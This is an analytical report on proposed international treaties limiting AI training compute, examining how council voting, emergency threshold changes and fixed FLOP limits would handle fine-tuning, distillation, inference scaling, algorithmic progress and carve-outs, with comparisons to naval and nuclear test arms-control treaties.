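In the book draft, the United States and China each have one of fifteen votes, and neither has a veto. The other thirteen governments, most of which have no frontier laboratory, could set the limits for both. An outvoted state could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

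Scher and colleagues give the two leading AI powers control because no agreement would work without them, and because changes come faster when fewer governments must agree. They expect that some other powerful states may join the council, which MIRI describes as consisting of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". The remaining parties can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and amendments take effect when its members agree. A European or Indian government that signed would therefore accept in advance whatever limits Washington and Beijing later chose.

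A larger council would act more slowly, because each new member would have a veto. If each member independently approved 90% of proposed changes, a council of two would pass 81% of them and a council of five would pass 59%. The real figures would differ because governments rarely decide independently of their allies and rivals, but adding vetoes would still make agreement harder.

### An emergency tightening on day 31

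Both drafts let the director-general act without a prior vote if waiting would create a security risk. He or she can immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that states must declare, or the boundary of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the council extends it.

Suppose a new training method lets a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP produce a model that matches the best existing ones. The director-general lowers the threshold above which training is banned from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, which stops an American laboratory from starting a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Thirty days later, China wants to keep the lower limit and the United States does not.

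Under the November draft, the ban returns to 10^24 FLOP on day 31, because a change without consensus fails. The laboratory still cannot start, because a run of that size needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. China can therefore keep blocking the run under the old limit, and the United States can do the same to Chinese runs. For any ordinary project that either government opposes, the effective limit is 10^22 FLOP, whatever happens to the higher figure.

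The lapse matters more where the inspectors have no such role. If the director-general had lowered the monitoring level from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, runs between those figures would stop needing approval on day 31, and China could not stop them one by one. The state that wanted fewer restrictions would get its way completely. The same would happen with a temporary ban on a line of research.

Thirty days may also be too short for changes that involve hardware, and an emergency change to the limit on undeclared clusters could lapse before governments had carried it out. If the director-general cut that limit from 16 H100s to eight, governments would first have to find the newly covered machines. The November draft then requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. By comparison, it gives states 120 days to gather their clusters when the treaty first takes effect.

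No single state can block the tightening under the book draft. The council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours and then votes. If all fifteen members vote, it takes eight votes to keep the ban at 10^23 FLOP and eight to defeat the change. But the council needs a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members, so six opponents can let the change expire by staying away. The ban then goes back to 10^24 FLOP, even if the other nine members all want the lower figure.

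The American laboratory would then submit its run to the agency, and the run would be approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, although the American government can appeal to the council. A director-general who still thought the run dangerous could therefore delay it for some time, but probably not against a determined majority.

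Neither draft has a rule on whether the director-general may issue the same emergency change again on day 31. If this is allowed, a temporary limit might stay in force indefinitely because the council could not assemble a quorum. If it is not allowed, even a short gap between limits could matter, since a data centre with 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at the efficiency MIRI assumes.

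The November draft also leaves unclear whether council members, each of whom can veto the technical body's decisions, can veto an emergency change during its first thirty days. If they can, the United States could cancel the tightening on the second day.

### A proposal to loosen the ban

Suppose several years of tests reveal nothing alarming, and the director-general proposes to raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. One veto would block the change under the November draft, while under the book draft eight votes could pass it even if the United States and China both objected.

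A deadlock would help whichever state entered the agreement with the best models. Both drafts let people keep using systems that exceed the limits if developers trained them before the treaty took effect. A country with weaker models could not catch up through training, because the limits are 10^24 FLOP for new runs and 10^23 for improvements to old models. If Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by the six to seven months that ChinaTalk estimates, an American veto would preserve that gap. However, Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, and a lead is less valuable when it can no longer grow.

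They also argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. The rule lets either member block a proposal to raise the compute limit, but it also lets either member block a proposal to lower it. Because algorithmic progress makes it possible to train more capable models with the same compute, a long deadlock at 10^24 FLOP loosens the ban without a vote. Their main answer is to restrict research into better methods. They concede that some progress may continue, and they provide for tests of newly trained models so that the technical body can tell when a limit needs to change. Either member of the council could still refuse to act on the results.

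The emergency power could also be used to raise limits, since it covers "time-sensitive changes" and not only reductions. During a large cyberattack, for instance, a director-general might raise the ban threshold to 10^25 FLOP so that governments could train a defensive model, which would take about twelve days on 10,000 H100s. The old limit would return on day 31, but the new model would still exist. The rules on approving individual runs would still give some protection, especially in the November draft, where both inspectors would have to agree. But neither draft requires more votes to raise a limit than to lower it, although a mistaken increase is harder to reverse.

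### How much the numbers leave to judgment

Both drafts allow carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and a carve-out can permit even a training run above the 10^24 FLOP limit, which is otherwise banned. The director-general has to consider the activity safe, but neither draft contains a test of safety.

The book draft makes a narrow exception harder to pass than a general loosening of the ban. A carve-out for one type of medical model needs two-thirds of the council, or ten votes if all fifteen members count, while loosening the ban for every kind of model needs at most eight. A group of states that failed to win a carve-out could therefore ask the director-general to propose a general loosening, which would be more dangerous. The November draft avoids this because a single veto can stop either change. It also makes exceptions easier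 to grant, because a carve-out stands unless one of the two governments objects.

The November draft adds a list of approved techniques, which the book draft lacks. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only methods on the list, and inspectors check the training code against it. A new method is therefore illegal above that threshold until the technical body adds it, so the body must decide what counts as new. Engineers constantly adjust their training code. The draft has the technical body approve a set of small modifications in advance, but someone will still have to judge whether a modification is small.

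The drafts leave even more undecided about which research is banned. The *Article VIII* that accompanies the book restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise capability or efficiency, and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November draft narrows this to work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" cut the compute required, and expressly permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery.

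The narrower November wording restricts less research but leaves officials more to interpret. The book's wording restricts a technique that makes training 5% more efficient. Under the November wording, someone has to decide whether a saving of 30% is dramatic, and whether several modest savings together are. In both drafts, a research division with a representative from each party answers such questions, sorts restricted work into "controlled" and "banned", and can propose changes to the categories themselves. Drafting errors add to the uncertainty. The November draft lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may change, but the list omits the article on research, even though that article refers back to the same procedure.

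Officials can also stop a run that complies with every numerical limit. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body may pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe to continue. This power has no thirty-day limit. After an emergency tightening lapsed, the director-general could try to achieve much the same result by pausing all runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, provided monitoring had found worrying capabilities or behaviors in that class. In the November draft, the United States or China could veto the pause. The book draft gives the council general oversight of the technical staff but does not require it to confirm a pause order.

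If governments disagree about whether a project has broken the rules, the council decides. The book draft requires only a majority. The November draft requires consensus for the council's own initiatives, so a finding against the United States or China would seem to need the accused country's agreement. Inspecting that country's territory also requires its consent. To compensate, the November draft gives both countries everything the technical body learns and expects each to run its own verification with its intelligence services.

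Both drafts also authorise any party to act without the council on "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the limits. The permitted measures range from sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, which the council reviews afterwards. The exact number is very important here because, under the presumption about unauthorised development, an unauthorised run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP legally counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, while an approved run of 9 × 10^23 does not. Two governments whose estimates of the same run differ by 20% could disagree about whether the treaty permits an attack on a data centre, though any attack must also be necessary and proportionate. Both drafts do at least prevent a developer from lowering its total by switching to less precise calculations, because they count either the raw number of operations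 or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

### The yearly review in the 2023 treaty

Miotti's treaty of 2023 has the same ban at 10^24 FLOP, but its "Moratorium Threshold" prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. The 50 to 100 models that MIRI's drafts would leave in service would therefore be illegal to run. Governments must also regulate systems above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The treaty defines FLOP as operations in 32-bit arithmetic and has no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers now use for most training, which is another reason governments could reach different totals.

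Under the article on "Threshold Revisions", the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. The text describes both thresholds as imperfect proxies and states that dangerous systems will need less computing over time. Another article commits the parties to negotiate to create an international agency, which would then be responsible for adjusting the thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

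These articles contain no voting rule for the yearly conference or the future agency, and they give no official emergency power. If researchers discovered the same new training method a month after a conference, the ban would stay at 10^24 FLOP until the parties met again and found a way to agree. In the meantime, the treaty would allow any government to impose a stricter limit on its own laboratories, but not on other countries'.

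The treaty also prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, regardless of compute. This might cover a small model trained with the new method. Until the agency exists, each government would decide for itself whether a project fell under this prohibition. States that disagreed would have to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They could also report a suspected project to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

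## Which projects would a fixed compute limit misjudge?

The November draft by Scher and colleagues defines enough terms to show how it would treat particular projects. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and requires approval from an American and a Chinese inspector for anything above 10^22. The table applies these limits to five invented projects. The "old model" is the one from the opening example, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement.

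| Project | FLOP that count toward a limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive fine-tuning runs on the old model | 9 × 10^22 each | Legal if the inspectors approve |
| A small student model trained on the old model's output | 4.8 × 10^22 | Legal if the inspectors approve |
| The old model, unchanged, with 10,000 times the computing per answer | 0 | Legal |
| A new model trained by a method that needs a tenth of the compute | 9 × 10^23 | Under the limit, but the method itself needs approval |
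| A new model for driving cars | 2.4 × 10^24 | Illegal without a carve-out |

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for similar gaps in US Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, and proposed a counting rule for each gap. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under both laws, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties such as reporting and safety testing, whereas under MIRI's draft it has broken a ban. A counting rule that catches too many projects would therefore do far more damage under the draft.

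### Two fine-tuning runs, each below the limit

Suppose a laboratory trains the old model on 214 billion tokens of computer code, stops at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and then trains the result on another 214 billion tokens. Together the two runs use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the limit on post-training. The draft would have banned the same work if the laboratory had done it in a single run.

No article of the draft adds successive runs together. The limit applies to "any post-training run", and a training run is defined as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". A government that wanted to stop the laboratory could argue that two planned stages form one process. The definition gives this argument some support, since its examples include curriculum training, in which a model works through its material in stages. The laboratory's government could reply that a run ends when the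 computation stops, which seems the more natural reading. The treaty draft that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same definition and therefore the same gap.

The limit misses this case, but the inspectors can still catch it. Each run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so either inspector can refuse the second one. The gap matters more below 10^22 FLOP, where runs need neither a report nor approval. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP total 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, and no inspector would have to look at any of them.

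Fixing this by adding all the runs together would catch the wrong people. A company might spend 9 × 10^22 FLOP adapting the old model to legal work and publish the result. A university that then spent 2 × 10^22 FLOP improving its Portuguese would break the limit, mostly because of computing that somebody else had used. Many models are built on earlier ones in this way. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives a figure of over 100,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

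Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several. They were looking for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general abilities. In DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study of how performance depends on compute, a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. The measurements scatter by about 1%, so an improvement of 2% is very likely to be real. The compute needed for that improvement, as a multiple of the original, is:

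0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. For the old model, the rule would count fine-tuning only from 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly ten times the draft's limit, so neither of the laboratory's runs would count. For an eight-billion-parameter model also trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the draft's figure. The draft's single limit is therefore much stricter than the 15% rule for large models and more lenient for very small ones.

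However, a measure of general improvement can miss a large gain in one field. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions and cite a training method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. For the old model, that is at most 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the limit would allow in a single run.

To judge the pair of runs better, a commission would need the data from both, test results from before and after each, and the model's training history. Under the draft, a laboratory's report must include the code, data and estimated FLOP of the run it is about to start. The report does not have to cover earlier runs, although the technical body may request further documents.

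### A student of an older model

In the second project, a laboratory trains a new model with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens that the old model wrote. Three amounts of computing contribute to the result:

training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

writing the text: 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

training the teacher: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Only the student's training clearly counts toward the limit. The draft has no rule that adds the teacher's training to the student's. Generating the text changes no parameters, so it doesn't meet the definition of a training run unless the parties treat the generation and the training as one process. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts synthetic data generation toward a model's total, which would bring this project to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

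The student also gets the higher of the draft's two limits. It starts with fresh parameters, so it is a new model and may use 10^24 FLOP, while a run that trains the old model directly may use only 10^23. The same uncertainty affects model expansion, in which developers add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and they would lower the threshold to match. But if a laboratory expands the old model from 70 to 140 billion parameters, the draft does not settle whether the result is the old model or a new one.

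Measurements of how much compute a teacher saves vary widely. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute. Orca, a student of OpenAI's models, used about a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. All these students date from before 2025, and a small model that does well on older language tests could fall much further behind on difficult work.

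More recent evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, they are making up for having less compute in some other way, but the comparison does not show how much distillation contributes.

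Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to regulate every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. Under the draft, this would outlaw all students of the 50 to 100 largest pre-agreement models, including one that only sorted email. The other is to divide the limit by about ten for models that learn from existing ones. The limit for students would then be 10^23 FLOP, the same as for post-training. The student in the example would still be legal, but laboratories would no longer gain by training a student instead of the old model.

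Allowing the student model may be only a small mistake. Anyone can already download its teacher, so a slightly weaker student adds little to what people can do, apart from running on cheaper equipment. The risk grows if the student surpasses its teacher, though reusing a model seems to save less compute in that case. In the reinforcement-learning experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, reusing an earlier model cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only two to five. A commission would have to test the student against the teacher. It would also want to know how the laboratory chose the training text, since a trillion tokens of routine answers would teach much less than the best solutions to a million hard problems.

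A dispute over Chinese developers' use of American models concerned matters that a FLOP count does not measure. According to Fudan University, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories on 23 February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own models. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 24,000, mentions similar accusations from OpenAI, and doubts that "distillation" is the right word. In the distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible answer, but customers of a commercial model usually receive only the finished text.

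If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the laboratories collected 16 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the old model's original training and too little to require a report under the draft. Anthropic objected to the source of the text and how the laboratories obtained it, neither of which affects the amount of computing. Inspectors see the training data in larger runs. An American inspector who found Claude's answers in a Chinese laboratory's data could withhold approval, and the draft has no rule on whether that would be a proper reason.

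### The same model with ten thousand times the computing

The old model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. In the third project, its operator has it make 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a hard problem and keeps the best. This takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A million such problems would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the largest training run the draft permits, and none of it would count because the model's parameters stay the same.

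The draft does not cap inference. The technical body may restrict how fast chips run or how they connect, but the purpose is to distinguish permitted inference from banned training. It can order a pause in training runs and demand tests of models from declared training. Read literally, the testing power excludes an unaltered model that predates the agreement. The notes to the draft suggest a broader reading, since they give the technical body reason to watch for prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better.

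Scher and colleagues chose to focus on training. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one dangerously. In August 2025, they also judged that it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. But they regard inference scaling as an early sign that this could change, and accept that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments will have to control its use as well.

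Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and programming, the gains continue, and a 10^5- to 10^6-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure how inference compute substitutes for training compute. The data also come from before 2025 and mostly predate models trained to reason at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that inference scaling improves models after training, but a reliable exchange rate for current models would require figures that companies rarely publish.

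Their remedy is to convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, then raises its inference compute from the usual 10^11 FLOP per request to 10^15. They treat this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute, and arrive at a total of 10^26 FLOP. The increase is actually four orders of magnitude, but the model would exceed the EU's threshold either way.

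The conversion would work badly in the draft. With 10,000 times the usual inference, the old model would count as at least 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 630 times the ban's threshold. But the model was already over the threshold at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the draft lets people use it because it predates the agreement. The parties would need a separate limit on how much an old model can be used, and a chemist who left one running overnight on a problem might exceed that limit.

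Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to discourage some of this, since every answer becomes more expensive, but that restraint is weakening. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price of a fixed level of performance 3.2 times a year, for models with published parameters. At that rate, in about four years 100 attempts would cost the same as one does now. The draft would slow the trend somewhat, because it restricts research into more efficient chips and lets the council cap their production.

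The limit clearly covers too little if extra inference takes the old model well past the best systems of 2025. A commission would need test results at several levels of inference to see whether performance was still rising at the highest level anyone could afford. It would also need to know what the operator does with the answers, because the million winning solutions could be used to train a student model, and only the student's own training would count toward the limit.

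### Better algorithms under the same limit

The fourth project is a new model that a laboratory trains with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, using a method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. The model is as capable as one that would once have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the ban threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, is a real example of this kind. It does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge than GPT-3 from 2020, although Epoch AI lists both with about the same training compute.

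If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 is:

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly reduction (r) | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what took 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 1.5 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

At the end of that period, a laboratory could use a training run too small to need a report to build a model as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent. Unless the parties lower the limits in the meantime, neither the ban nor the inspectors will effectively restrict models at that level of capability.

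The draft assumes that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. This comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates, which imply halving times between six and eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the compute needed falls by a factor of about four a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year.

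Other work points to much faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between two and 400 per year, with a median of about ten. The paper calls its method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's best guess is also a factor of ten, with an 80% interval of two to 50, and it found error bars in the literature ranging from 1.1 to 300.

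MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress at 16× or 60× per year, depending on how one averages the data, and forecasts about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter thought 60× was too high but 3× too low. The draft's limits would last about a year and a half under MIRI's own estimate, compared with more than four years under the draft's assumption.

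The 2024 study concerned a model's first large training run, while MIRI's higher figures are for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some developer has reached it. MIRI's figures also include gains from distillation and post-training. Catch-up progress seems more relevant to a treaty of this kind, because models above the limit already exist and laboratories can learn from them.

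A cap on compute might itself slow the decline in the compute needed for a given level of performance, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), researchers retrained older and newer kinds of language model at small scale and found that the benefit of the main improvements depended on the amount of compute. At 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while an earlier estimate for progress over the whole decade was 22,000. Most of the measured gain came from two changes, the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, this implies that past progress would have looked far less dramatic if training runs had not kept growing. The largest runs have grown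 about five times a year. If a treaty held them at 10^24 FLOP, part of the yearly reduction might disappear.

That would favor the draft, but the evidence is thin. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, which a limit on FLOP doesn't restrict. Scarce compute can also push developers toward efficiency. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described how Chinese laboratories that lack advanced chips have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions to keep pace.

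The draft responds mainly by restricting research. Scher and colleagues argue that if methods keep improving threefold a year, governments will have to lower the size of cluster they monitor just as fast. Starting from 16 H100s, the threshold would fall below a single chip after about two and a half years, and in time governments would have to watch home computers. *The Closing Window* (2026), using a range of three to 60 times a year for the rate of improvement, similarly concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate.

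If the research restrictions held progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the gap between the draft's two limits would take more than 17 years to close. How long the limits last therefore depends mainly on the article that restricts research, which contains no numbers. The list of approved techniques is a second safeguard, and it would keep the fourth project illegal until the technical body added the new method.

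Both safeguards deal with methods, and it is unclear how far they extend to data. The draft defines a term for the methods behind frontier models that includes curating and generating data, but the article on research does not use that term. It restricts "improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A laboratory that hired a thousand mathematicians to write better exercises could say that its training method had not changed. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, this omission could matter more than any of the algorithms on the list.

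A commission judging the fourth project would want to test the model at intervals during training and compare it with earlier models that used the same compute. The draft gives it access to copies of the unfinished model. It could also estimate the yearly reduction better than anyone can today. Epoch AI attributes much of the uncertainty in current estimates to missing data, since companies often do not disclose their training compute. The technical body would have a FLOP figure for every declared run.

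### A driving model above the ban

In the last project, a car company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of road video and sensor readings. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, though real driving models may need far less. The model can steer through traffic and predict when a pedestrian will step off the kerb, but it cannot write software or plan an experiment.

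The fixed compute limit makes this project illegal, and an unauthorised run of that size would fall under the draft's presumption that the developer is seeking superintelligence. The limit is too broad here, and the draft's carve-out for self-driving vehicles is meant to correct that. The company has to ask for the carve-out because the permission for research on specific applications does not raise the limit on training.

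Medical models are harder to judge. A group of hospitals might train the old model on clinical records and journals with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the post-training limit. The clause on carve-outs mentions medical technology and provides for runs above 10^24 FLOP and for easier approval between 10^22 and 10^24, but it does not mention the post-training limit. Its general wording probably allows an exception here too, though a government that opposed the project could dispute that.

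A commission could also infer less about danger from the label "medical" than from "driving". After its extra training, the hospitals' model would probably keep most of the old model's general abilities, and the biology it learned for treating infections might help somebody cause them. The commission would need to test its general abilities and whether it could help cause infections, compare the results with the old model's, and find out who could use it.

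For the driving model, the commission would mainly have to confirm that the data contained little besides traffic and that the model failed tests of general ability. It would also have to consider whether someone could later adapt the model for other uses. The fixed limit helps here, because any later training would count as post-training and could use at most 10^23 FLOP per run, about 4% of the compute already used to train the model.

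The commission would have to make its first decision before training began, when there was no model to test, so it could approve the run in stages. The company would train up to 10^24 FLOP and hand over a copy for testing. The commission would approve the remaining 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP only if the model could still do nothing but drive.

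## How did fixed numbers hold up in arms control?

Governments have written numerical limits into arms control treaties since the 1920s, and usually only the governments themselves could enforce them. Sometimes a country designed a weapon to fit just under the limit, much as a laboratory might stop a training run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. In other cases the limit was clear, but rivals could not measure each other's weapons well enough to check compliance. Some of these limits still held for years.

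### A carrier too small to count

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also capped total aircraft carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy, according to the official text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924).

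The Washington Naval Treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. An 8,000-ton ship with a flight deck was therefore not a carrier. It was also not a capital ship, the treaty's term for battleships and the like, unless it had a gun wider than 8 inches. Japan could build any number of such ships without using any of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance.

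The Japanese navy designed the *Ryujo* to fit this gap. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the navy first planned an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, then decided that 24 were too few to be useful. It added a second hangar without enlarging the hull, which doubled the capacity to 48 aircraft, though only 37 could operate at once. To save weight, the builders left out almost all the armour. The resulting ship was flimsy and unstable, and after the ship's first year in service the navy had to remove two of its main guns and add ballast.

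The five powers closed the gap when they signed the London Naval Treaty in April 1930, only five months after construction of the *Ryujo* began. Article 3, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined an aircraft carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft that could take off from it and land on it. The *Ryujo* now took up about a tenth of Japan's carrier allowance, and Japan completed no other ship of the type.

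Japan had not broken the 1922 treaty, so other governments could only change the text. They did so quickly because they were already negotiating a new treaty, mainly about cruisers. If Japan had started building small carriers in 1923, it could have had several at sea before the definition changed.

The new definition depended on a ship's purpose rather than a number, which created a different borderline. Under Article 3, a cruiser with a landing deck was not a carrier unless it was designed or adapted exclusively as one. In 1936 another London treaty changed the test to ships "designed or adapted primarily" for aircraft (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). "Primarily" covers more ships than "exclusively", but somebody has to judge what a ship is mainly for. This is fairly easy with warships, because a flight deck is visible from the air, but a training run has no comparable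 outward sign of its purpose.

Cruisers were a bigger problem than the *Ryujo*. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many cruisers a country could have. Navies treated the maximum as the standard design and competed to build ships of exactly that size. According to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used this freedom to build cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships. Cruiser totals were not limited until the 1930 treaty.

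The battleship limits worked as their drafters intended for more than a decade. They required the five powers to scrap over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), and ended an expensive building race. Weight and gun size were good things to limit because foreign observers could roughly check both and no navy could hide a battleship.

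The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, which seemed the most important weapon at the time. It also let each country convert two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The U.S. Navy notes that this encouraged conversion instead of scrapping, perhaps unintentionally. Carriers later mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty because it no longer accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and a better definition of a carrier would not have changed that.

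### Measuring 150 kilotons from another country

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons only underground, because a 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere else (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987, *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*). In 1974 they agreed to limit the size of underground tests too. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations were to leave the number blank in the treaty for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their summit. The leaders chose 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

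The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was to apply from 31 March 1976. A test of 149 kilotons was legal and one of 151 was not, but neither government had instruments at the other's test site. Each had to estimate the yield, meaning the energy of the explosion, from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. The strength of these waves, expressed as a magnitude, rises with the logarithm of the yield:

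magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the geology of the test site. Under Nevada, where the United States tested, hot rock deep below the surface absorbs part of the signal. The main Soviet site in Kazakhstan stands on older, colder rock that carries the waves better, so an explosion of the same size there produces a larger magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 4.05 in Nevada and 4.45 in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test at exactly the legal limit would register as:

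4.45 + 0.75 × log10(150) ≈ 6.08

An American analyst who applied the Nevada value to this signal would get:

(6.08 − 4.05) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.71, and 10^2.71 ≈ 510 kilotons

The legal test would look more than three times too large. American analysts knew about the difference and corrected for it, but disagreed about how large the correction should be. An analyst who corrected for only half of the difference would estimate about 277 kilotons and still report a violation. Even with the right value of *a*, an ordinary measurement error of 0.1 in magnitude, in either direction, would give a 150-kiloton test an estimated yield as low as 110 kilotons or as high as 204.

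The parties anticipated a different problem with the limit, which was accidental breaches. Designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, and the Soviet side pointed out that a test might therefore exceed the limit. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a device that physicists expect to yield 145 kilotons but that turns out more powerful. After talks in 1974 and 1976, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

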